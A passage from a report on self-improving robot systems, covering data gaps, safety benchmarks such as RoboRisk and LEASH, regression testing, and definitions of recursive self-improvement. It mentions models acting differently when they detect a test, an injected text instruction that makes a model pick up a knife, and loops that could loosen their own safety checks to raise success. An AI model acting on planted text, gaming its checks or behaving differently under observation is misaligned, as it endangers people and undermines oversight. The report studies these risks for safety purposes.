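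Goldberg doubts that the obvious substitutes will close the gap soon. Simulation works well for walking and flying, but handling objects depends on tiny deformations and changes in friction, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for paid work, then learning from the data they collect there. His example is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Its sorting machines collected 22 years of data in four years while handling over 100 million packages. The Robot Report contrasts his view with that of Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, who expect large amounts of data to produce capable humanoids within a few years.

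The figure of 100,000 years assumes that data collection won't speed up. Wang said Unitree could afford 10,000 test robots, which would record 100,000 robot-years in a decade if they ran around the clock. But Goldberg stresses that the data must also be varied, and 10,000 robots opening the same drawer would add little. Automated practice has so far produced mostly narrow data, such as Tether's 26 hours with a toy pineapple and a bowl.

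The figure also assumes that robots need as much data about movement as language models need text. ZAP's results count against that, since it matched GPT-6 Astra on ten real tasks after training on 40 simulated ones. Pikus and colleagues found that before training, the model already identified the right objects, destination and order in 95% of simulated scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct. Training raised that share to 85%. If general pretraining already teaches a model what a task requires, it needs robot practice only to learn the movements.

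That reply is weakest for tasks that involve delicate contact, which are Goldberg's concern. Dong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 4% of RoboDojo's precision tasks when it controlled the robot directly. They also report that a model-driven robot in another study failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. ENPIRE's pin insertion suggests that practice on real hardware can help, at least when the task resets automatically and success can be checked reliably.

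Goldberg is also a co-author of the ENPIRE paper, and the two positions overlap. ENPIRE's agents combined motion planning with a trained network to pick up scissors, which is similar to the mix of engineering and learning that Goldberg recommends. A coding agent may reduce the effort of conventional engineering without removing the need for data. Goldberg still described the shortage of data as a central problem in a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

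Reliability is a separate obstacle. The 98.3% success rate at packing phones means two failures in 120 trials. At that rate, a robot would spoil a package about every two and a half hours, which may be too often for a factory. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts requires about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At 20 attempts an hour, that takes one arm 150 hours and eight arms about 19. Unlike ENPIRE's search, this testing can be split almost evenly among robots, so automatic resets and checks could save more time in testing a finished policy than in finding it.

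### Evidence from development work

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is the closest thing to a timed comparison of people and AI on robot programming. The company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other.

In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) then gave most of the same work to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. A researcher only connected the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to a new task.

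Much of the gain on these tasks came from quickly finding the right way to connect to the robot's camera and laser sensor. An experienced roboticist would probably have been much faster than the human teams, and because there was only one team in each condition, differences between the teams could also have affected the times. The model still couldn't fetch the ball reliably. It could get behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it controlled the ball poorly. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to fetch it. The experiment also involved no low-level control of the robot's joints. It provides evidence of a large speed-up in connecting to and programming a robot, but little evidence about the long period of practice and correction that follows.

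Robot companies have published much less. The Executive Brief's *NVIDIA's ENPIRE lets AI coding agents autonomously run robot training overnight* quotes Jim Fan, a director of AI at NVIDIA and a senior author of ENPIRE, as saying that part of his laboratory now improves itself overnight and researchers read the results the next morning. He gave no figures for how much sooner the laboratory finishes its projects. Wang's speeches about Unitree's loop contain forecasts but no development times.

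No company appears to have published a comparison of how long it takes to develop a robot product with and without such a loop. The measured gains come from single laboratory tasks, for which researchers chose the task, built the equipment and usually began timing after the set-up was complete.

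## What can go wrong when a robot system changes itself?

Most of the loops described so far keep a change if it raises the success rate, $J$, which measures only how often the robot completes the task. They can therefore keep a change that causes damage along the way. Suppose a new program opens the drawer in 18 of 20 attempts instead of 12, but once pulls so hard that a glass falls off the cabinet and breaks. The loop keeps the program because its success rate is higher. If someone notices later, they can restore the old code in seconds, but that won't repair the glass.

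A loop could also measure $H$, the share of attempts that cause harm, and keep a change only if

$$J(x_{k+1}) \ge J(x_k) \quad\text{and}\quad H(x_{k+1}) \le H(x_k).$$

Someone has to define harm, and a short test will usually miss the rare, serious kind. If a program causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 30 attempts has only a 3% chance of including one.

### Harm that a success rate misses

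*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) introduced RoboRisk, a benchmark that scores harm and success separately. It has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot arm. Some instructions are dangerous in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others are harmful only if the robot carries them out in the obvious way, such as moving a cup to its coaster when a laptop lies between them. In some of the remaining tasks, something unexpected happens during the movement, such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket while the arm is lifting a dumbbell. In others, the scene contains text with a harmful instruction, or the robot has to remember a warning, such as an allergy the user mentioned earlier.

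People judged each run as harmful, safely successful, or safe but incomplete. A harmful run could not count as a success, so GPT-6 Astra got no credit for bringing a cup of milk to the right basket because it had carried the milk over a power strip.

Six frontier models caused harm in 9% to 77% of runs, counting potential harm such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, over 276 simulated runs, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, over 13 runs on a real arm, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. On the real arm, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 2 of 13 runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 5. Some of the harm came from clumsy movement rather than bad judgement, as when Grok 4.7 struck the table and a camera.

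Models may also behave more carefully when they detect a possible test. In early versions of *SayDo* (2026), another benchmark with hidden hazards, models often detected a possible test if they met a hazard straight away, so the benchmark now starts with one or two ordinary tasks.

### When the world doesn't wait

In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight vision-language models steer a simulated robot through city streets, past pedestrians, vehicles, and patches of oil and water. At each step, the model received camera images and chose a short move, a turn or a wait. On the busiest version of 36 routes, they compared a simulation that paused while the model computed its next action with one that kept running.

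| Average over eight models | World paused | World running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without a collision, hazard or traffic violation | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per trip | 3.31 | 40.68 |

The robot succeeded slightly more often in the running world, but it had 12.3 times as many collisions there. About 84% of them happened while the robot was waiting for the model to choose a move. Collisions during the robot's own movements also nearly doubled, probably because the model chose those movements from outdated images. The two versions used different prompts, and the one for the running world encouraged shorter moves, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

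Raising the models' reasoning effort above the default left completion almost unchanged, at 94.8%, but increased collisions to 62.0 per trip. A loop that measured only completion could keep that setting.

A loop can also reduce harm if its training data records harm. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on recorded trips, with simulator records that can be used to penalise safety events. The training cut collisions per 100 metres to about a ninth of the rate with prompting alone.

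### How an improvement can break something else

RoboRisk and the paused-world comparison both tested models that stayed the same. A system that changes itself adds further hazards. The first is regression, where a change damages something that used to work. Suppose the agent fixes the drawer task by making the gripper close harder, and the robot uses the same gripping routine to pick up eggs. The robot could then crush the eggs, and the drawer tests wouldn't detect it.

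In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how much changing one skill can affect a robot's success at a whole task. In simulation, two robot arms fitted a peg into a hole by running four trained skills in sequence. The researchers replaced one version of the reaching skill with another and left the other three skills unchanged. Depending on the versions, the success rate of the whole sequence rose by as much as 55 percentage points or fell by as much as 59.

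Retraining a neural network can damage an old skill even when the retraining isn't aimed at that skill, because the same weights serve many skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Nguyen and colleagues treat it as a safety problem as well as a learning problem, since an update can raise average performance while removing a rarely needed behaviour that prevents injuries. Suppose a robot has learned to stop when a hand enters the drawer, and a hand enters in one test out of 100. Losing that behaviour lowers the robot's overall success rate by one percentage point, which a two-point gain elsewhere would hide.

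A skill library can spread a bad revision to other tasks as easily as a good one. In *RoboRSI* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent revised a grasping skill on one task, and 42 successful attempts at other tasks then used the revised skill. A bad revision would have reached those tasks too, and it could remain in a library like ASPIRE's, which never rechecks its entries.

Someone could also tamper with what the robot stores. In one simulated RoboRisk task, text on a tablet led GPT-6.1 Sol to pick up a knife when the user had asked for ketchup. Such attacks rarely worked on the stronger models. But a robot that writes its own lessons might save a false instruction and follow it long after the text is gone, a risk that RoboRisk doesn't test.

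Stored experience can cause trouble even without an attacker. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a study of self-evolving software agents whose safety training gradually weakened as they accumulated their own memories. The agents also introduced security flaws by accident when they made and reused tools. For robots, the survey also lists physical wear as a risk. If a joint loosens and the robot's model of itself stays the same, every safety check that relies on that model becomes less reliable.

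These changes also make earlier safety tests outdated. A RoboRisk score applies to one model in one harness. After a loop has rewritten the harness 30 times, the old score may be a poor guide to the robot's current safety.

### Testing a change before keeping it

The usual protection against regressions is to rerun old tests before accepting new code. RoboRSI, which Wen and colleagues used to develop a household cleaning robot, gives each skill a stated outcome, such as "the object is in the bin". After a failure, a reviewing agent searches the record for the first skill that missed its outcome, because a physical failure often starts several steps before it is visible. The system may revise only that skill and the parts beneath it. The revision must pass functional tests and a replay of recent runs from every task that uses the skill.

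In round 25 of the cleaning work, the robot held a wrapper over the correct bin and never let go. The arm had reached the right position for looking at the bin, but the software reported that it had missed. The agent corrected the placing routine, which then passed a replay of the four most recent runs, and the next placement succeeded. Replaying old records can show that new code handles the same data correctly, but not how a new movement will push or bend an object. Progress over the 104 rounds was uneven, with one run placing only one object after some earlier runs had finished the whole clean-up, though the tasks varied between runs.

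In their survey, Dong and colleagues found that only a few of the systems they compared require that performance on older tasks doesn't get worse. They also say research in this area has largely overlooked physical safety and security.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, measured what two protections catch and what drawbacks they have. They damaged 12 updates to a simulated robot's skills by adding random noise to the network weights. The first protection, a gate, tested the old and new versions on 30 fresh attempts each and accepted the new one if its average reward was no more than 10% lower. It stopped all 12 damaged updates, though the researchers had made the damage large enough that this was nearly certain. It also rejected 22.5% of the updates they hadn't damaged, though some of those may have been worse than the versions they were meant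 to replace.

The second protection, rollback, accepted every update and restored the previous version if reward fell more than 15% below its recent level. It caught 9 of the 12. All three misses were in one run, where no drop exceeded 15%. On a physical robot, rollback also takes effect only after the robot has run the worse version.

Small losses can add up if each version is allowed to be up to 10% worse than the one before. Five updates that each lose 9% will all pass, and the robot will end up with 62% of its original reward. Also comparing each update with a fixed earlier version would prevent this.

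Rerunning the whole sequence takes time, but less testing can be just as accurate. In Qin and colleagues' peg-in-hole study, testing the updated skill alone gave the right decision in 75% of 48 cases, the same as rerunning the whole sequence. Rerunning the sequence only when the updated skill scored close to the old one gave the right decision in 81%, with half as much testing as always rerunning it.

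The tests also need to describe the behaviour that matters. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) studied agents that edit their own skills. The skills passed 71.0% of hidden tests when the agents' regression tests accepted only the exact old output, and 90.3% when lasting tests specified the required behaviour instead.

### Protecting the weights that old skills need

For neural networks, training can include a penalty for changing weights that older skills rely on. A common form is

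$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ before retraining, and $F_i$ estimates how much the older skills depend on that weight. A large $\lambda$ protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn. RoboEvo² uses a similar penalty.

A penalty that keeps important weights near their old values doesn't guarantee that the old behaviour survives. *Self-Regression-Test* makes a similar criticism of capping how fast an agent's skills may change, which it says "limits change, not breakage". The robot still has to repeat the old tasks to check that it can do them.

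Another approach is to store skills separately. Nguyen and colleagues report that LEGION, which adds new components to its memory as tasks arrive, had an average forgetting score of zero over ten manipulation tasks. But some forgetting is useful. After an engineer replaces a gripper, for example, the robot should discard what it learned about the old one's grip.

### Limits and checks during a task

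A robot also needs protection while it tries out a change. ENPIRE provides some through movement limits that its agents can't edit. Xiao and colleagues' results show that agents can find good policies within fixed limits, but not how many accidents the limits prevent.

Such limits work for positions, speeds and forces, but they can't easily rule out putting a phone in a bowl of water, since the arm may stay within them all as it moves to the bowl.

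A badly placed limit can also score very well in a test. Qin and colleagues built a safety shield that removed at least 98% of rule violations on five of six simulated tasks, mostly by cancelling the robot's movements, because the forbidden zone lay in the middle of the workspace. With the shield on, the robot completed no tasks. The original evaluation measured violations but not completed tasks, so its results did not show this problem. Without the shield, only one of the six policies succeeded at all, in 2% of attempts, so the experiment is more useful for learning how to test a shield than for estimating how much a shield reduces performance.

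LEASH, the safety system that Zhu and colleagues tested on RoboRisk, checks the meaning of an action as well as its path. A small, fast model looks at the current camera images and gives a safety score at three points: when the user gives an instruction, before each action, and, during a long action, just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something. These last two operations can be impossible to undo. If the score at check $k$ is $s_k$, the robot may proceed only if

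$$s_k > \tau_k,$$

where $\tau_k$ is a threshold set for that check. A rejected instruction ends the task. After any other rejection, the main model has to find a safer action or stop. The main model and the checks all receive the same written safety policy.

| Model and setting | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without | Safe success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, simulation | 11.2% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
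| GPT-6.1 Sol, simulation | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, simulation | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, simulation | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, real arm | 23.1% | 0.0% | 53.8% | 84.6% |
| Grok 4.7, real arm | 76.9% | 38.5% | 23.1% | 53.8% |

In simulation, the checks added less than 2% to the running time and less than 1% to the cost for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Four models caused no harm on the real arm with LEASH, but each had only 13 runs, which is too few to rule out a true harm rate of up to about 20%. None of the four completed the two real tasks that involved people most directly, moving a cleaver around a hand and handing someone a small knife.

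Zhu and colleagues did not test the written policy and the checks separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Based on the records, both appear to have mattered. In simulation, the first check blocked about half of the unsafe instructions and, for the two GPT models in the cost figures, the main model, which had been given the policy, refused the rest.

LEASH is part of the harness, which many self-improvement loops rewrite. If the checks slowed an agent down, it could raise its success rate by loosening a threshold or editing the policy. A developer who combined LEASH with such a loop would therefore have to lock the checks, as ENPIRE locks its movement limits.

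### Certification and human approval

In their survey of humanoids that learn after deployment, Nguyen and colleagues propose five layers of protection. The first limits how much one update can change. The second tests the update in a simulator or a learned model of the world. The third rejects any update that weakens a protected set of safety skills, and the fourth checks that the robot's goals still match what its operator and users want. The fifth lets people pause learning, restore an earlier version and mark parts, such as a tested walking controller, as off limits.

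No humanoid system in the survey explicitly enforces the third layer. The second layer depends on a simulator that becomes less accurate as the robot wears. If all five layers fail, a humanoid may still need a way to limit the damage. SafeFall, one system in the survey, does this by predicting when a fall is unavoidable and positioning the robot to protect its most vulnerable parts.

According to the survey, existing safety standards apply to robots whose behaviour is fixed and certified by engineers before deployment. They offer no clear way to handle or recertify a robot that changes afterwards. There is also no agreed method for auditing an update, and it is unclear whether the manufacturer or the operator is responsible if the robot injures someone through a behaviour it developed itself. A certificate for such a robot would have to cover the process for approving updates as well as the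 version tested.

If people had to approve every experiment, such as each of the 86 ideas that ENPIRE's agents tried for pin insertion, they would again be doing much of the work that these loops remove. It is more realistic for people to approve the limits and tests in advance, then review the few versions that will leave the laboratory. Code and written skills are easier to review than network weights.

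Software could check each update against written rules before a person sees it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adapting ShieldAgent, a program that checks other agents' actions against safety policies. Its recall was 90.1%, so it missed about one violation in ten.

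## Which of these systems improve themselves, and which improve how they improve?

Most of the loops in the earlier sections make a robot better at something, but an engineer who retrains the robot every week does that too, so better performance alone doesn't make a system self-improving. Dong and colleagues set out conditions a system must meet for its progress to count as self-improvement. They reserve "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change how they improve.

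### What counts as a change to the system itself

Deciding whether a system changes itself requires a boundary around it. Dong and colleagues describe a robot agent in development cycle $k$ as

$$\mathcal{A}_k = (F_{\theta_k},\, H_k,\, B_k), \qquad H_k = (\mathcal{T}_k,\, \mathcal{O}_k,\, \mathcal{M}_k).$$

$F_{\theta_k}$ is the foundation model with weights $\theta_k$, and $B_k$ is the body, including its sensors and any hand-held tool. The harness $H_k$ consists of tools $\mathcal{T}_k$, control logic $\mathcal{O}_k$ and memory $\mathcal{M}_k$. A program for opening a drawer is a tool, and so is a vision-language-action model (VLA) that the foundation model calls. The drawer and the simulator in which the robot practises belong to the environment, but Dong and colleagues make an exception for the simulator and count revisions to it.

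A system improves itself if, over repeated cycles, it uses experience from its own tasks to change one of these parts, then keeps the change and reuses it in later attempts. CaP-Agent0 doesn't qualify, because it corrects its program during an attempt but starts the next one from scratch. Most systems that redesign a robot's body don't qualify either, since they search for one design for one task and never reuse it.

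A stricter standard also requires each change to pass the acceptance rule on later tasks. Many systems do not meet it. Dong and colleagues' main comparison covers 29 systems that revise memory, tools or control logic. Eight keep changes without any check, and four more require only that the new version runs.

Unchecked changes can still help. SimplEvo is one of the eight, and its notes helped a great deal in new scenes. But a weak check can reject very little. In AID-SR, a system that designs flexible, trunk-like robots, 96.2% of the designs passed a feasibility check, but only 26.7% completed their task after training.

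### What makes an improvement recursive

Dong and colleagues split the improvement process into two parts, $\Phi_k = (\mathcal{P}_k, \mathcal{V}_k)$, where $\mathcal{P}_k$ proposes changes and $\mathcal{V}_k$ selects which to accept. In ordinary self-improvement, the same $\Phi$ keeps producing better versions of the robot system. In recursive self-improvement, experience also turns $\Phi_k$ into $\Phi_{k+1}$, which then produces the next change.

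Suppose a coding agent learns that a drawer opens more reliably if the gripper closes harder. That improves the robot. If the agent also learns to read the force measurements before it edits any movement code, that changes how it makes improvements, and it may repair its programs for cupboards and jars faster as well.

A changed process can also be worse than the old one, for instance if the force measurements distract the agent from a camera fault. Dong and colleagues therefore consider recursion shown only when the changed process makes the next improvement better than a frozen copy of the old process would. Let $G(\Phi, x, b)$ be the rise in held-out success when process $\Phi$ works on robot system $x$ with budget $b$. The condition is then

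$$G(\Phi_{k+1}, x, b) > G(\Phi_k, x, b).$$

Both sides need the same $x$ and the same $b$. Otherwise the larger gain might come from an easier starting point or from extra attempts.

The idea of a system that improves how it improves comes from software. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Newer systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine test their rewrites instead of proving them useful. These programs improve themselves by writing code, so one that gets better at coding may also get better at improving itself. But a robot that gets better at opening drawers doesn't get better at writing robot code. For its improvement to be recursive, something learned from opening drawers has to carry over to the part of the system that proposes or judges changes.

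Dong and colleagues label a system "recursive" in their tables if a kept change reaches $\Phi$, even if no one has shown that the change helped. Seven of the 29 systems get this label, including ASPIRE, EmbodiedRSI and MEMENTO. MEMENTO gets it because it revises its evaluator, though nothing from the later search for robot code can improve the scoring.

A system with "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) in its name does not necessarily improve how it improves. Dong and colleagues find that RoboRSI only comes close to a recursive change, and that another system, EmbodiRSI, improves a robot's policy with a fixed learning method.

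### Other places to draw the line

Dong and colleagues' basic test looks at which part of the system changes. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, pays more attention to who does the changing. Jiang sets four conditions:

- **Autonomy:** once the loop has started, no person supplies goals, judgements, corrections or approvals.
- **Freshness:** the experience comes from the current version of the agent, not from an old dataset.
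- **Durability:** the update lasts beyond the attempt that produced it.
- **Recurrence:** each updated version becomes the starting point for another cycle.

A self-evolving agent must also do at least one of three jobs itself: choose the tasks, judge the attempts or write the updates. Jiang calls this self-reference. A loop that meets the four conditions without it is a "fixed loop".

Jiang uses a matrix $\Gamma$ to record which sources take part in each job. The rows are the jobs of choosing tasks, judging attempts and writing updates. The columns are four sources: a person who acts during the run, material that people fixed beforehand, the environment, and the agent. An entry is 1 if the source takes part in the job. A system is autonomous only if the person's column is all zeros, and self-referential only if the agent's column has at least one 1.

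SimpleVLA-RL trains a VLA by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of simulated tasks. Jiang gives it a 1 in the second column for each of the three jobs and zeros everywhere else. It is a fixed loop because people chose the tasks, the success test and the learning algorithm in advance. PEAR trains its reasoning model in much the same way and gets the same scores. It still clearly meets Dong and colleagues' basic conditions, since it changes the agent's own foundation model and keeps the new weights. But if Tang and colleagues decided during training when to add the long tasks, PEAR would fail the autonomy condition too.

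RECAP, by contrast, gets a 1 in the agent's column because it retrains its value function on the robot's own attempts. But Jiang excludes it as not autonomous because operators take over during some attempts. Nobody took over in the T-shirt experiment, but it would still fail the autonomy test because a person judged every attempt. Putting the objects back by hand would be acceptable, since Jiang treats resets as part of the environment.

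Chen and colleagues classify systems by the standard they improve against. They call the process bounded self-refinement if the standard is fixed and comes from outside the system. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, there is no fixed outside standard, and the system also changes its criteria for improvement or the way it improves. Nearly all of the papers in their survey describe bounded systems. ASPIRE would count as bounded, because success in the simulator always determines which programs it keeps, however large its skill library grows.

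Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, take a view closer to that of Dong and colleagues. They define recursion as gains in a system that increase its capacity to produce further gains, which repeated optimisation alone doesn't establish. They conclude that in some limited settings AI systems have improved how they produce updates, but that no study establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

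Dong and colleagues' definition is the most useful of these for robots because an experiment can test it. It is also compatible with judging a system by an outside standard. Even if a robot system wrote its own criteria for success, people would need a test it couldn't edit to find out whether it had improved.

### Six systems compared

| System | What changes | What proposes changes | What judges them | What later work reuses | What stays frozen |
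|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Reward code, and the policy that trains on it | GPT-4 | A scoring program written by people | The best reward, within one task | GPT-4, the simulator, the scoring program |
| ENPIRE | Training code and the robot's policy | Coding agents | A success check that agents wrote and people reviewed | Code within one task, and one written summary for a second task | Language models, success check, resets, safety limits |
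| ASPIRE | Robot programs and the skill library | Coding agents | Success on practice scenes, and a second agent's trial of each skill | Skills, in other tasks | Language model, vision and movement functions, acceptance rules |
| RECAP | Weights of the policy and the value function | A fixed training method, with corrections from operators | People, with the value function spreading their judgement over each attempt | The policy and all the data | The training method and the pretrained starting network |
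| PEAR | Weights of the foundation model | A fixed learning algorithm | The simulator | The new weights, in other tasks | The learning algorithm, reward and arm controller |
| RoboEvo² | Policy weights, skills and repair notes | A coding agent and a fixed training method | Success checks and tests on development tasks | The policy, skills and notes, in later rounds | The coding agent's language model, training method and acceptance rules |

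The next table shows how these systems are classified under two of the definitions. RoboEvo² isn't in Dong and colleagues' comparison, so its entry is based on applying their conditions to the system's design. Under Jiang's definition, only the RECAP entry is Jiang's own verdict, and the rest are based on applying the published conditions.

| System | Dong and colleagues' definition | Jiang's definition |
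|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Policy training, not self-improvement | Fails recurrence, because each new reward trains a new policy from scratch |
| ENPIRE | Policy training, not self-improvement | Self-evolving only if the coding agents count as part of the agent |
| ASPIRE | Recursive | Self-evolving, because the model that uses the skills also writes them |
| RECAP | A reference case, because people set the practice, reward and data | Fails autonomy |
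| PEAR | Self-improvement | Fixed loop |
| RoboEvo² | Recursive, because stored repairs guide later ones | Self-evolving, because its coding agent writes the repairs and skills |

The ENPIRE experiment can be described in two ways, depending on what counts as the agent. If the agent is only the neural network that inserts the pin, a separate, unchanging language model is improving it from outside, an arrangement Jiang treats as a fixed loop. If the agent also includes the coding agent and the robot, it is rewriting its own tools.

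A system can also count as self-improving when people contribute a great deal of work. People chose the main tasks and starting models in all six systems. The definitions differ mainly in which of these contributions people may keep making once the loop is running.

### Why ASPIRE counts as recursive and ENPIRE doesn't

After repairing the radio task, ASPIRE's coding agent stored advice in a library that it can read when it debugs another task. The library is therefore both a product of earlier improvement and an input to $\mathcal{P}$, the part of the system that proposes changes. For Dong and colleagues, that makes the change recursive.

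They don't count RATs, although it also collects programs and memories and reuses them across tasks. Advice on how to repair a program qualifies, but a stored program that does the task is an ordinary tool. The distinction is a fine one, and in practice one library entry can be both.

ENPIRE's agents arguably change their improvement process more deeply than ASPIRE's do, because they rewrite the training code that produces the policy. But Dong and colleagues found that Eureka, DrEureka and ENPIRE each revise their training methods within a single task. No robot system in their review reuses a revised training pipeline on later tasks. They consider such reuse the most direct route to recursion and describe that route as "still empty".

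The lessons that ENPIRE's agents carried from pin insertion to the graphics card task weaken that verdict. The agents' summary described how the training methods had developed, so it was knowledge about how to improve a robot, stored as text much like ASPIRE's skills. It was an attempt to avoid what Chen and colleagues call "scientific amnesia", in which AI research systems get better results from one project to the next without accumulating any knowledge of method.

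Dong and colleagues' table also weakens the single-task argument for treating ENPIRE differently. It lists MEMENTO and EmbodiedRSI as reusing their changes only in later attempts at the same task, yet labels both "recursive". A better reason is that ENPIRE's loop didn't include the transfer. Xiao and colleagues arranged it themselves, once, whereas ASPIRE routinely stores and checks skills.

On a consistent reading, ENPIRE made one change that affected the improvement process, but did not do this over repeated cycles. The experiment had no comparison group, so it is unknown whether the change helped.

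### How close robot studies have come to a fair comparison

Dong and colleagues reviewed robot systems, including some they label recursive, and found none whose developers had compared a changed improvement process with a frozen one, using the same starting point and budget. Studies usually report that performance was higher at the end, which would also happen if an unchanging process kept running. Dong and colleagues suggest *Scale and Selection* as a model for the missing experiment, since it kept the proposer fixed and varied only the acceptance rule. But people chose both acceptance rules, so neither was a product of the loop.

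ASPIRE's test on a real robot comes closer, because it compared how many tokens an agent needed with and without a stored skill. That measures the speed of improvement, which is what recursion should change. However, the researchers chose three skills to suit the three tasks, so they didn't test the process as the loop had left it. A skill that explains how to open a drawer may also have supplied part of the solution.

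RoboEvo² is a second near miss. When Liu and colleagues let the harness change along with the policy, the policy gained almost twice as much in three rounds as it did with a frozen harness. They tested the policy without the harness, so the better harness must have helped by producing better training data, or more of it.

This is the strongest sign of recursion in the six systems, but it isn't proof, because Liu and colleagues tested the policy on tasks it had already practised. Once the harness had stored a working way to open a certain drawer, it could produce many examples of opening that drawer without getting better at repairing new failures. Both versions also had three rounds, but they may have used different numbers of attempts or tokens.

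*FREEEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison with software agents. A coding agent improved the prompts, skills and workflow of a second agent by following a text file that explained how to run such a project, including how to use the evidence it collected. An outer agent revised this file and judged each revision by the quality of the agents it produced. The researchers then froze the learned file and compared it with the hand-written original, using fresh agents that neither file had helped to improve.

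In four test environments, the original file raised held-out scores by at most 1.1 percentage points, while the learned files raised them by 2.2 to 13.8. The learned files did better than a version that a language model had rewritten without seeing any results, so the gain came from experience, not just clearer instructions. A file learned on conversation tasks raised the agent's score on visual puzzles to 64.3%, from 55.4% before any improvement.

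Kong and colleagues ran each search once and then tested the resulting agent three times, so the smaller differences could be due to a lucky search. The outer agent used the original file throughout. The study therefore shows that experience can produce a better improvement process, but not that the better process can improve itself.

### The missing experiment, step by step

A robot version could use ASPIRE, since attempts in simulation are cheap and its library is easy to remove.

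1. **Save the original process.** Before any practice, store $\Phi_0$: the coding agent's instructions, an empty library and the acceptance rules. Let the loop work through a set of development tasks, then store the result as $\Phi_1$. Freeze both.
2. **Choose new tasks.** Neither process should have met them, and some should need movements that the library doesn't describe. Otherwise $\Phi_1$ may win by looking up an answer.
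3. **Give both processes the same start.** For each new task, have an agent with the full library write one program without debugging it. Give a copy to each process, so that both begin with whatever the stored skills contributed to that first draft.
4. **Give both the same budget.** Each gets the same language model, 50 attempts per task, the same limit on tokens and the same human help. $\Phi_1$ may consult its library while it repairs the program, and $\Phi_0$ may not.
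5. **Judge the results from outside.** Test the final programs on held-out scenes, with a success check that neither process can read or edit. This matters most if the loop has changed its own acceptance rule, because a more lenient rule would make its internal scores rise.
6. **Repeat the development stage.** Build several libraries from separate runs, since one lucky library could decide the result.
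7. **Add a control.** Have a language model rewrite the agent's instructions without any robot experience, as Kong and colleagues did, and test that version too.

The table shows how to read three possible results. In the last row, the researchers skipped step 3 and let each process write its own first draft.

| Start, original process | Start, changed process | End, original process | End, changed process | Interpretation |
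|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 65% | Evidence for recursion: 15 more points from the same start |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% | Evidence against: the stored lessons didn't help with repairs |
| 30% | 45% | 50% | 65% | No evidence of recursion: both gained 20 points, and the lead came from stored skills |

A fourth possibility is that $\Phi_1$ ends below $\Phi_0$ because old lessons lead it towards the wrong repairs. That would be stronger evidence against recursion than a tie. A tie would be weak evidence if both processes ended near 100%, because the tasks would have been too easy to show a difference.

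The experiment needs many tasks because some will suit one process by chance. Suppose the difference between the two gains varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Detecting an average advantage of 10 points, by the usual statistical standards, takes about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8 \times 30}{10}\right)^2 \approx 71$$

tasks. With 50 practice attempts and 50 test attempts per task for each process, that makes 14,200 attempts for one library. A single real arm at 20 attempts an hour would need about 30 days without a break, and eight arms would need just under four. The harder part would be building 71 physical tasks, each with its own reset and success check, so it makes sense to start in simulation and confirm the result on a few real tasks.

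The resources used to produce $\Phi_1$ don't belong in the comparison, which is only about whether the process has become better. They do matter for deciding whether the change was worth making. If the development stage used 9,000 attempts and the new process saves 20 per task, then after 450 tasks it will have saved as many attempts as development used.

A positive result would show that the process had improved once. To test whether such gains build on each other, researchers could give $\Phi_0$ and $\Phi_1$ equal budgets to revise the improvement process, then compare the two new processes on further tasks. If the process derived from $\Phi_1$ produced larger gains, the first improvement would have contributed to the second.

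## Is "self-evolution" the right name?

When Wang Xingxing spoke of enabling robots "to evolve themselves", he claimed more than self-improvement. "Evolve" suggests a process like the one that produced animals, and "themselves" suggests that the robots run it. Either claim can be true without the other, since dogs can evolve under a breeder's direction and people can teach themselves the piano without evolving.

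### What evolution requires

Biologists often state the conditions for evolution by natural selection in a form that goes back to Richard Lewontin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, individuals must vary, offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. These conditions do not require living things. People have applied them to the immune system and to the spread of ideas, and they can also apply to computer programs.

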